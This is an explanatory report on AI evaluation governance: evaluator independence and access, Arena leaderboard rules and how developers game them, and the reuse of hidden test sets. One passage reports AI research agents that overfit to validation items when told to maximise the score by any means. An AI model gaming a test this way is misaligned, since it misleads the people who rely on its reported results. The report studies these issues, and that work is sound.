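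Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR may set its own priorities within one large training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR had proposed. None of the four was asked to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise, which he takes to mean the same access an employee has.

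Outside evaluators also need employees at AI companies who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who heard about the dismissals have a reason to tell outside evaluators less.

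### Do the donors undo the independence?

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the evaluators have a deeper problem. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, takes up one condition from an open letter by the AI Evaluator Forum, apparently the September one, which is that companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". He argues that most of the group's own twelve members don't meet it. His case has four premises:

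1. Staff move freely between AI companies, charities and evaluators.
2. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that pay for the evaluators.
3. Putting a charity between the investor and the evaluator doesn't remove the investor's influence.
4. An evaluator is independent only if a reasonable outsider would see it as free from undue influence.

He supports the first premise with two careers. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, later worked for the charity Longview Philanthropy, and now runs the evaluator Guidelight. Rajiv Dattani was METR's chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Dattani's positions connect two evaluators with each other, not with a developer. Evaluators with such ties may share blind spots, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators. Hedley did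 work for a developer, but former employees can be harsh judges, as OpenAI's three dismissed researchers have been. It matters more whether someone still owns shares in the developer or hopes to return, and neither career history shows that.

The second premise has some support. METR names Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources, both part of the network of charities Bak-Coleman has in mind. METR also grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which appears to have received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of that foundation's two chief executives was married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. But METR's donors also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR's public summary gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell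 how badly METR would suffer if any one donor withdrew. Bak-Coleman's diagram likewise shows who is linked to whom but not how much each link matters. He made it with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report errors.

Bak-Coleman supports the third premise with an analogy, asking how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid the inspectors. Most would distrust the inspectors, because oil companies want to hear that their products are clean. The analogy fits less well than it seems to, because many of the charities that fund AI evaluators do so out of fear of an AI catastrophe. An evaluator who wanted to please them would report more danger. An investor in Anthropic might also welcome bad news about OpenAI. These ties could bias results in several directions, which is a reason for caution but doesn't support the suspicion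 that evaluators go easy on the industry.

The fourth premise takes its wording from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The policy's test is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less after seeing its staff's conflicts in full. The policy covers the people who work on a particular assessment, while Bak-Coleman applies the test to donors and careers across the whole group. That is a fair extension, because a sceptical reader won't care which form the conflict takes. However, he offers no evidence of what outsiders think and no example of a donor or former employer changing a finding. He says he is concerned with the structure and its legitimacy, not anyone's intentions.

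The missing example is a serious gap in judging whether METR's results are accurate, but it matters less to whether rivals will accept them, since a company that dislikes a score needs only a plausible reason to reject it. So far the companies have not used this reason. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR, and Anthropic has been in talks with it. This is only weak evidence that they would accept a damaging result, because each company could limit what METR looked at.

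METR responds to such doubts by promising to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. It also says that independent funding helps keep its research accurate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR needs good relations with the companies and that this affected how it designed the exercise, including an option for companies to leave silently. METR removed some details that supported its main claims and did not explicitly note each removal. It showed companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

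Bak-Coleman is right that "independent" is too strong a word for organisations with these ties. But the evidence of influence on published reports concerns access rather than donors. METR could replace a foundation that withdrew, particularly after receiving commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it could not get OpenAI's transcripts from anyone else.

### What each remedy secures

| Remedy | Money | Access | Publication | Staff |
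|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers can allow for the funder's interests | Readers learn who has the answers | Readers learn that something is missing | Readers can allow for personal ties |
| Hold-out answers | No effect | Developers can't fit models to them | No effect | No effect |
| Recusal | No effect | No effect | No effect | Removes people with a direct stake |
| Pooled industry fund | No single company pays its own assessor | No effect without the company's consent | Depends on the contract | Depends on the fund's rules |
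| Public money | Removes the industry as payer | Needs legal powers as well | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency |
| Assessor chosen by someone else | A lenient report no longer wins the next job | No effect without the company's consent | Depends on the contract | The chooser can screen for ties |

Disclosure is the easiest of these, and it would have prevented most of the anger over FrontierMath, but readers still have to guess how much less to trust the results. Recusal is harder in a small field. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and few people understand both AI systems and a subject such as biological weapons. A rule that excluded everyone who had ever worked for a developer would remove many of the people who know what to look for.

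In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit that would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that is about $10 million to $50 million each, close to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. They cite the auditor Arthur Andersen as a warning. It earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. They also want assessors to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom must.

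With the fund, an assessor's income would no longer depend on keeping any one company satisfied. If an assessor now earns a fifth of its income from each of five developers, a harsh report on one of them puts that fifth at risk. With a fund, the offended company would still owe its contribution and would have no say in who got the next assignment. But the companies as a group may prefer mild tests, and a voluntary fund has to keep them willing to pay. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, should start the fund, which makes it especially important who runs it.

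Public money avoids that problem but makes the assessor answerable to politicians. The policy group Fathom proposes government licensing of evaluators, which would let the state set standards for them. But if each company could still choose and pay its own licensed evaluator, lenient evaluators would win more business. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's head, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients.

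Even if a fund or an agency chose and paid an excellent assessor, developers could still refuse the assessor access. Only a contract or a legal power can prevent that. Draft EU rules would give the European Commission access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the systems that run it, and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, supports the draft partly because it would reduce the scope for long court fights over what the Commission may see.

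## How leaderboard rules change what developers do

A benchmark keeper with no ties to developers can still publish a misleading ranking, because developers adapt to whatever raises a score. The keeper's rules for entering, scoring and publishing affect how much of what developers do improves their models and how much only makes them look better.

### What a high rank earns

Developers care about leaderboards because other people act on them. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat vote-based rankings such as Arena's as a credible sign of quality. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation in which funders allocate money partly on benchmark scores and journalists choose which scores the public hears about. A single first-place result may therefore bring a developer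 customers, press coverage and investment.

There is less evidence on how much developers gain from ranking high. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compares Arena's ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Models within 150 rating points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the traffic, but good models would attract users without a leaderboard. The 150-point range is also wide, since the leader would win about 70% of votes against a model at the bottom of it. The paper cites *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, for the broader premise that leaderboards influence how companies develop models.

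People who choose models at work can be more sceptical. In interviews for *More than Marketing?* (2024), practitioners generally did not base their final decisions on benchmarks, and one venture capitalist said that "public benchmarking has become like propaganda." Nearly all the interviewees in product and policy jobs also looked for other information. Still, some used scores as a first filter, so a rank has commercial value even if it only gets a model onto the shortlist.

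### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena's leaderboard, which began in 2023, is a good place to see the effect of rules, because a model's score depends on who else enters and how often they meet. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each AI model i a strength Rᵢ and assumes that

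Pr(i beats j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. If vᵢⱼ is the number of votes for i over j, the software maximises the sum of vᵢⱼ · log Pr(i beats j) over all pairs. Only the differences between strengths affect the probabilities, so Arena can rescale and shift the results to match the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss.

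Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, and B wins 60 of 100 against model C. A's odds against B are 1.5 to 1, which gives it a lead of about 70 points, and B leads C by the same amount. The formula therefore puts A 141 points above C and predicts that A would win 69% of votes between them, even if voters have never compared the two directly. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, but it also means that votes on one pair of models can change the rating of a third.

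The best models have similar ratings. When Hays and colleagues wrote in early 2026, the top model was winning 58% of votes against the one in twentieth place. That is a gap of about 56 rating points, or about 3 points per place on average, so a small random error in a rating can move a model several places.

### The best of many tries

A developer that can test models privately can profit from such errors, just as one that held FrontierMath's answers could have picked the luckiest of several versions. If ten equally good variants each get a private rating with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points, the best will score about 15 points too high on average, because the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. With K variants, the expected gain is

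E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] · σ

where the Zs are independent standard normal draws and σ is the standard deviation of the error. A 15-point lead implies winning only 52% of votes, but at the spacing of early 2026 it was worth about five places.

The gain shrinks as votes accumulate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses this formula to estimate that entering 27 variants gained 45 points in a sample with a median of 163 comparisons per model. The projected gain from voting error falls to 10 points at 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model joins the live leaderboard. These gains imply errors of roughly 22 and 5 points, so the 10-point error in the example would fit a model with several hundred votes.

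Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing among them is partly ordinary product development. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the error, the best of ten would appear about 22 points above average. Half of that gain would be real improvement and half would be luck. Hays and colleagues point out that a keeper can remove the luck by discarding the private votes and rating the released model only on new ones. The remaining gain would reflect what Arena's visitors like, which may differ from what other users need.

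### Private testing at Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had an unannounced policy of letting selected developers test many model variants at once without publishing every result. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most. The researchers combined records of about 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, with comparisons they collected from the site themselves. They found 27 private variants from Meta in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models.

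Singh and colleagues also entered identical copies of a model to see whether chance alone could give them different ranks. One copy ranked several places above another, although the confidence intervals for their scores overlapped.

Arena chose which models visitors saw, and it showed some companies' models much more often than others. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) shared 29.7%. Some of this difference may have an innocent explanation, because visitors probably prefer to see strong models. But a larger share gives a developer both a more precise rating and more of visitors' prompts and preferred answers, which it can use for training. When Singh and colleagues increased Arena data from zero to 70% of a model's training mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from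 Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it made no corresponding gains on outside benchmarks.

Arena also removed open and closed models at unequal rates. It officially listed 47 models as retired but had stopped showing 205 of the 243 without notice, and 64% of those 205 were open. A retired model's rating rests on old votes, while the competing models and the visitors' questions keep changing. Singh and colleagues argue that removals on this scale can violate the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry formula and make the ranking less reliable.

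Many of the investigators worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They disclose this and say they began investigating when one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. Most of the comparison records are public, so outsiders can check the shares of data. The count of private variants would be harder to check because it appears to rely on data the team collected from the site.

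Arena promised a consistent sampling rate in December 2024, after Cohere's first questions, but Singh and colleagues say the disparities continued. Arena later published a reply to their paper, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes the extent of the concerns as debated. Arena has kept private testing, which Hays and colleagues listed among its services in March 2026. Even Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for it, because it lets the public try models in development without knowing who made them.

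The dispute over Llama 4 Maverick concerned which version had been rated. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised the Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the score of the model that people could download. More votes would only have made the wrong model's score more precise. Singh and colleagues note that Arena could not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one available to the public. A keeper can address this fairly easily by obtaining the model the same way ordinary customers do and rating that version.

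### Practising for the kind of test

A developer can also raise a score without luck or a special version by using what it knows about a test to prepare a model, while keeping the test items out of the training data. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues introduced the term *training on the test task* for this in 2025. A company that expects a multiple-choice science exam might train its model on thousands of other multiple-choice science questions. A search for leaked test items would find nothing, but comparing the model's score with other models' scores would still be unfair, because a model that has practised the format may beat a more capable one that hasn't.

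One remedy is to give every model the same preparation before testing it, which researchers call *tune-before-test*. The benchmark's keeper trains each model by the same method on the same practice tasks, which are of the same kind as the test, and then tests all the models on different items.

Suppose model A would score 70% without practice and model B would score 68%. If both developers pay for enough practice to add 6 points, A still wins, 76% to 74%, and their spending hasn't changed the order. If B's developer cares more about first place and pays for 10 points while A's pays for 6, B wins, 78% to 76%. But if the benchmark's keeper gives both models so much practice that any earlier practice hardly matters, A might score 82% and B 80%, and B's developer would have little reason to pay for practice of its own.

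Yatong Chen, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt model this contest in *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026). The keeper first chooses how to test, and developers then compete for a high score by investing in improvements that help only on that benchmark. They examine whether these investments reach an equilibrium, where no developer would gain by changing only its own, and whether the resulting ranking matches the models' underlying ability. They also analyse tune-before-test as a way to change the developers' incentives. This approach assumes that underlying ability can be separated from preparation for a particular test, which isn't always clear, since practice on competition mathematics might teach a model some mathematics as well as the format.

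A simpler case from Raman and colleagues shows why spending may never settle. Two developers compete for a prize worth 1, and each unit of investment costs 1. A developer that has invested d units more than its rival wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−8d)). If both have invested the same amount, either gains by adding a little more. If one has invested 0.22 and the other nothing, the leader wins 85% of the time. The laggard can then do better by jumping to 0.44, which gives it the 85% chance and a net payoff of 0.41, compared with 0.15 if it does nothing. The first developer then has a reason to jump too. Spending doesn't settle in this example because a small lead brings a large reward, and the same is true if the 8 in the formula is replaced by any number more than four times the unit cost. A keeper could probably calm such a race by treating nearly equal models as tied.

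To give every model the same training before a test, a benchmark's keeper must be able to train them all, but many companies sell access to their models without releasing the weights. The resulting scores also measure what a model can do after that extra training, whereas someone who plans to use the model as sold wants to know what it can do without it. For that buyer, the developer's own training on the task may be a benefit.

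### Entering copies

Even if Arena banned private testing, a company could enter the same model several times in public. Hays and colleagues model this as a game in which each company has a fixed set of distinct models and chooses how many copies of each to enter. A company gains only by finishing first on the leaderboards it cares about, such as the one for open-weight models.

The present ranking method provably rewards copying. With enough models and votes, a company benefits from entering another copy of any model that has a real chance of first place, unless the company is already almost certain to win. Each copy collects its own votes, which gives the company another chance at a lucky score. Adding a copy also slightly changes everyone else's ratings, but that effect fades as votes accumulate. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one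 of them enters five copies instead, it has 5 of the 14 entries and a 36% chance.

Hays and colleagues simulated new Arena votes, treating the ratings from 1 January 2026 as correct. In the simulation, adding a single extra copy of a model raised its rank by seven places or more in some cases. The gains were larger in categories with few votes per pair of models, such as coding.

The proposed rule, *You-Rank-We-Rank*, requires each company to rank its own models. The leaderboard's keeper then caps each model's score at the lowest score of any model its company ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model whose true rating is 1500. If its first choice scores 1490 and the other copy 1510, the second score is cut to 1490. If the first choice scores 1510 and the other copy 1490, neither score changes. Either way, the company's best score is that of its first choice, so entering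 the second copy doesn't raise it. Under the present method, entering two copies with a 10-point error would raise the company's best score by about 6 points on average.

If companies rank their models correctly, the rule can't increase the largest error in the ratings. But a company may have reason to misrank them if its closed model is slightly better than its open one and only the open one can win a leaderboard. Ranking the open model first prevents an unlucky score for the closed model from lowering the open model's rating. An honest mistake in the ranking can also keep a good model's rating too low, however many votes the model receives. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest applying the cap only where the models' confidence intervals overlap.

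The proofs assume that all voters have the same underlying preferences and that their votes differ only by chance. Real visitors want different things, so the rule might work less well on the live site. The rule also assumes that every entry is public, so other rules would have to cover private testing. Hays and colleagues see a use for private tests under this rule, because a company could run them to learn how to rank its own models.

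### Combining many tasks into one rank

Many leaderboards combine results from dozens of tasks, and the method of combining them affects how easily a developer can reach first place. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. They assume that one developer tries to reach first place while its rivals leave their models unchanged. The developer can win a task's vote by training on that task's test data. The table gives the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to put a typical (median) model first on each of two well-known test collections, MMLU and the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

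| How the leaderboard ranks models | MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Matching or beating each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate against all models | 44.5 | 22 |

When a leaderboard ranks models by average score, a large gain on one task can make up for small deficits on the others. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 2 points across ten tasks, or 20 points in total. Raising one of its scores from 60% to 100% would put it ahead. When the ranking uses average win rate instead, beating a rival by 40 points on a task counts no more than beating it by 1, so the developer has to improve on many tasks.

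The difference matters less for models already near the top. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough for 14% of the models (about three) under the average score and 5% (about one) under the win rate. Gordienko and colleagues also assume that training on a task gives a perfect score there and changes nothing else, although leaked data often helps less than that. They prove that finding the smallest set of tasks is computationally hard in general under the win rate, but this offers little protection in practice because standard software solved the problem for both collections.

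Win rates have a disadvantage too, because they depend on which models are in the table. Adding or removing a third model can reverse the order of two others. The Stanford team that runs HELM, a major collection of language-model tests, used win rates at first but chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly for this reason. Win rates are the hardest method to exploit by training on test data, but they give developers a reason to care about which other models enter. A keeper that adopts win rates should probably calculate them against a fixed set of models.

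Most benchmarks also give every item the same weight. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask which weights would steer a laboratory towards useful work. In their model, a keeper announces the weights and a laboratory then decides how much to spend on each kind of training. The laboratory wants a high score but dislikes cost and risk. The keeper wants the improvements that society values most, after subtracting their cost and the burden of risk. For a single item, the best weight is

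v = x·w / (x + r·s)

where w is the item's value to society, x is how readily spending improves it, s is the variance of the random noise in its score, and r is the laboratory's dislike of risk. Suppose two items are equally valuable and equally easy to improve, with w, x and r all equal to 1. If the noise is 0.25 for one and 4 for the other, their best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The noisy item counts for a quarter as much, because the laboratory won't invest much in an improvement that may not show up in its score.

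Haupt and colleagues then audited a standard set of test items. They estimated social value from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. Very few items involved activities that workers wanted improved, and the mathematics tests scored poorly on this measure. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, was the cheapest way to improve performance on about half of the items. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, was cheapest for only 14%. Weighting all items equally may therefore push laboratories towards fine-tuning. The estimates of noise and cost come from models far smaller than today's leading ones, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for setting particular weights.

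The formula depends on the keeper knowing what society values. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' wishes don't account for the needs of consumers, students and scientists, or for safety. Rivals may also not accept the ranking, because a developer that loses under one set of weights can object to the values behind them. Equal weights are also a choice, but a keeper can defend them without claiming to know what everyone should want.

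### Whether competition makes models alike

A shared leaderboard might lead developers to build similar models. In Raman and colleagues' game, each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics, and its payoff is its weighted win rate against the others minus its costs. Developers that turn investment into ability in similar ways tend to build models with similar strengths, although their models can remain different if each developer has an advantage in a different area. Overall performance converges if returns on investment diminish and developers that are behind keep working on their weak areas.

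Arena's data from March 2024 to September 2026 fit this last pattern fairly well. Developers improved more where they lagged, and a gap 10 points larger went with about 5 more points of improvement at the next release. The distance between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53% from July 2024. But Raman and colleagues found little sign of a common profile of strengths and weaknesses. Google's and Meta's models, for example, remained relatively strong in creative writing and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong at following instructions.

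The game assumes that developers care about their win rate rather than their rank, and Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused the convergence. Whatever the cause, the narrower gaps make the tricks described above more valuable. If the gap between first and tenth place halves, a lucky 15 points will move a model up about twice as many places among the top ten.

### Rules a keeper can adopt

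| Rule | Behaviour it discourages | What developers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Testing many variants and showing only the luckiest | Keep early models away from the leaderboard |
| Rate released models only on new votes | Relying on luck in a private test | Choose the variant that visitors like best |
| Limit the number of private variants | Testing variants in bulk | Test one batch after another |
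| Rate only the version on public offer | Entering a special version, as Meta did with Maverick | Tune the public version to the test |
| Make developers rank their own models | Entering copies | Misrank models to protect one of them |
| Show and retire models by the same criteria | Seeking special treatment to collect more data | Gather similar data from their own users |
| Give every model the same preparation | Training on the test task | Refuse to let the keeper train their models |
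| Report a tie when confidence intervals overlap | Spending heavily on tiny leads | Compete for the edge of the tied group |

Some of these rules work only in combination. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of about three private variants at a time. If each score has a 10-point error, that would cut the gain from luck from about 15 points to 8. But a developer that tested four batches of three could choose among twelve variants and gain 16 points. Singh and colleagues therefore also want Arena to publish every score permanently, which would reveal the extra batches. Fleisig and colleagues found that even impartially run leaderboards are vulnerable to deliberate vote manipulation, which needs separate safeguards.

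Rating the public version on new votes would probably be the easiest change to start with, since an honest developer would lose almost nothing by it. Publishing every private score would be harder, because it could reveal a company's unfinished work to its rivals. A leaderboard also needs the leading models in order to attract visitors, so a large developer can threaten to leave if it dislikes a rule. Singh and colleagues think some of Arena's problems built up through concessions to large companies. A keeper could resist that pressure more easily if it announced its rules well before a major release, when no company yet knew whether they would help or hurt its next model.

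## Whether test items should be public or hidden

A benchmark's keeper also has to decide who may read the test items. If it publishes them, anyone can look for mistakes in the answer key and repeat a developer's run, but the items also spread across the web and can end up in training data. If it hides them, developers can't easily train on them, but outsiders have to trust that the questions are fair and the answers correct.

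Benchmarks have had problems with both public and hidden test items. SWE-bench Verified was public, and leading models could reproduce parts of it from memory. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, and more than a year passed before anyone announced that 42% of them contained errors.

### How a hidden test wears out

Even a hidden test reveals some information about its contents each time its keeper reports a score. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains the danger with an example known as Freedman's paradox. Suppose a researcher has data on people's blood pressure and on hundreds of foods they eat, none of which affects blood pressure. A few foods will still correlate with it by chance. If the researcher keeps only those foods and fits a model to the same data, the model will seem to explain blood pressure quite well. A developer makes the same mistake by choosing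 a model because of its test score and then citing that score as proof of quality.

The size of the error depends on whether the developer reacts to earlier scores. Suppose a test has n items and a developer submits k models, all chosen before it sees any result. The probability that at least one measured score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

so the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n). With 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, that is about 0.03, or 3 percentage points, if we leave out constants. A million submissions would raise it only to about 0.04. But if each submission responds to earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k/n), which is about 0.3 for the same 1,000 submissions.

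*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that produces this faster growth on a test with yes-or-no answers. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random answers, keeps those that score slightly above 50%, and answers each item the way most of the kept lists did. This majority vote combines the lists' small advantages over chance. On 10,000 items, the combined list should score about 57%, although it would score 50% on new items. The error is 7 points rather than 30 because of the omitted constants, but four times as many submissions would roughly double the error.

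Tests with more possible answers per item are harder to exploit in this way. Feldman and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove a smaller upper bound on overfitting for such tests. With 1,000 possible answers per item, the worst case in this example falls from about 0.3 to about 0.1, again ignoring constant factors.

### The Ladder rule

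Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell competitors less. The keeper chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and then treats each submission as follows:

1. It calculates the submission's error rate on the hidden items.
2. It compares this with the team's best published error rate so far.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than the step size, it publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest step.
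4. Otherwise it shows the old best rate again.

If a team's best published error rate is 20% and its next submission has an error rate of 19.5%, the team sees 20% again and can't tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse. A submission at 18.7% lowers the published figure to 19%. A later submission at 18.3% doesn't change that figure, because the error rate would now have to be below 18%.

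This defeats the attack with random answers because nearly all the lists get the same reply. With one-point steps, a team can improve its published score at most about 100 times, however often it submits, so the replies contain little information about the 10,000 answers. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n answers, the error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which is about 0.12 for 1,000 submissions and 0.13 for a million. They also prove that no rule can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), or about 0.03 here. Because the two bounds differ, a better rule might exist.

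A keeper may not know which step size to choose, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. A new submission must beat the previous best by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two submissions' penalties across items. They tested it on 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Only a few places in the top ten changed. Competitors had barely overfitted in that contest, so the test mainly shows that the rule does little harm to honest competitors.

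The rule is weaker if a competitor can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that compares each submission with every place on the leaderboard, whoever sent it. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes another attack on earlier leaderboard rules and a new algorithm that withstands it better.

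The Ladder is also better suited to running a contest than to helping buyers choose a model. It gives an accurate score only for a team's best entry, but many buyers want to know how much worse a company's cheap model is than its expensive one.

### What happened to ImageNet

The theory gave good reason to worry about ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, because researchers had tuned their models on the same test images for nearly a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to check for damage. They took 10,000 photographs dating from about the same years as the originals from Flickr, the original source, and had online workers label them under the original instructions. They did something similar for CIFAR-10, a smaller set of tiny images in ten categories.

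Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The ranking, however, hardly changed, as four of the ImageNet models show:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
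| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S and L_S′ are a model's error rates on the old and new test sets. L_D and L_D′ are the error rates it would have on unlimited images collected in the old way and the new way. The first bracket measures how far researchers had fitted the model to the old test images. The second measures how much harder the new kind of image is. The third is chance variation from sampling, which is rarely more than one percentage point with 10,000 images.

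The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older models did. If researchers had overfitted to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they followed the longest period of tuning. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was about 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a gain of 10 points on the old test went with a gain of about 11 on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were a little harder. When they used only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models got almost exactly their original scores.

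Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) also found that most gains carried over when they compared the public rankings of more than 100 Kaggle competitions with final rankings on data that the organisers had used only once. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and found no evidence of overfitting from reuse.

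Several things may explain why reuse did so little harm. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who care only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder rule. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image models make many of the same mistakes, so testing another one reveals little new about the test set.

A third possibility is that a successful method is usually simple to describe. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI research agents on eight datasets. One agent developed a model by trying many designs and scoring each on validation data (items set aside for comparing designs). A second summarised the winning design in as few as 32 tokens. A third used only that summary and the training data to build its own version, which usually did about as well. A summary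 that short can't hold much information about particular test items, which suggests the original gains were real. The first agent also did at least as well when it learned only whether each attempt beat its previous best.

The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues let them read the validation items and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of the 102 times the score improved, it was more than 10% better on those items than on untouched data. Reading the items therefore seems much more dangerous than seeing many scores, at least for models trained from scratch on a fixed dataset.

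### Whether the lesson holds for language models

In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt (2026), who helped devise the Ladder, asks why benchmarks worked even though researchers ignored the statisticians' advice to lock test sets away. He answers in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks are good at ranking models, and that rankings tend to hold on new data even when the scores change. His most striking example is ImageNot, a set of messy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

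This is reassuring for a researcher comparing two designs. It is less useful to an official who wants to know whether a system has reached a certain level, because every score changed by more than ten points when systems were tested on a careful copy of ImageNet.

Hardt doubts that even the rankings are reliable for language models. In the ImageNet contests, researchers could compare designs trained on the same images. Today each developer gathers its own data from the web, and outsiders don't know what a model was trained on. A weaker model may rank higher because its data happened to prepare it better for the test, so he favours giving all models the same preparatory training first.

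Test items can reach training data by several routes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists copies of a benchmark's files, collections of example answers used for fine-tuning, and blog posts and teaching materials that work through the benchmark's questions. Some developers may also include test items on purpose. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, give an early example of the effect on scores. In 2023 GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes another early comparison, in which several models scored as much as 10 percent higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on similar problems that researchers had written themselves.

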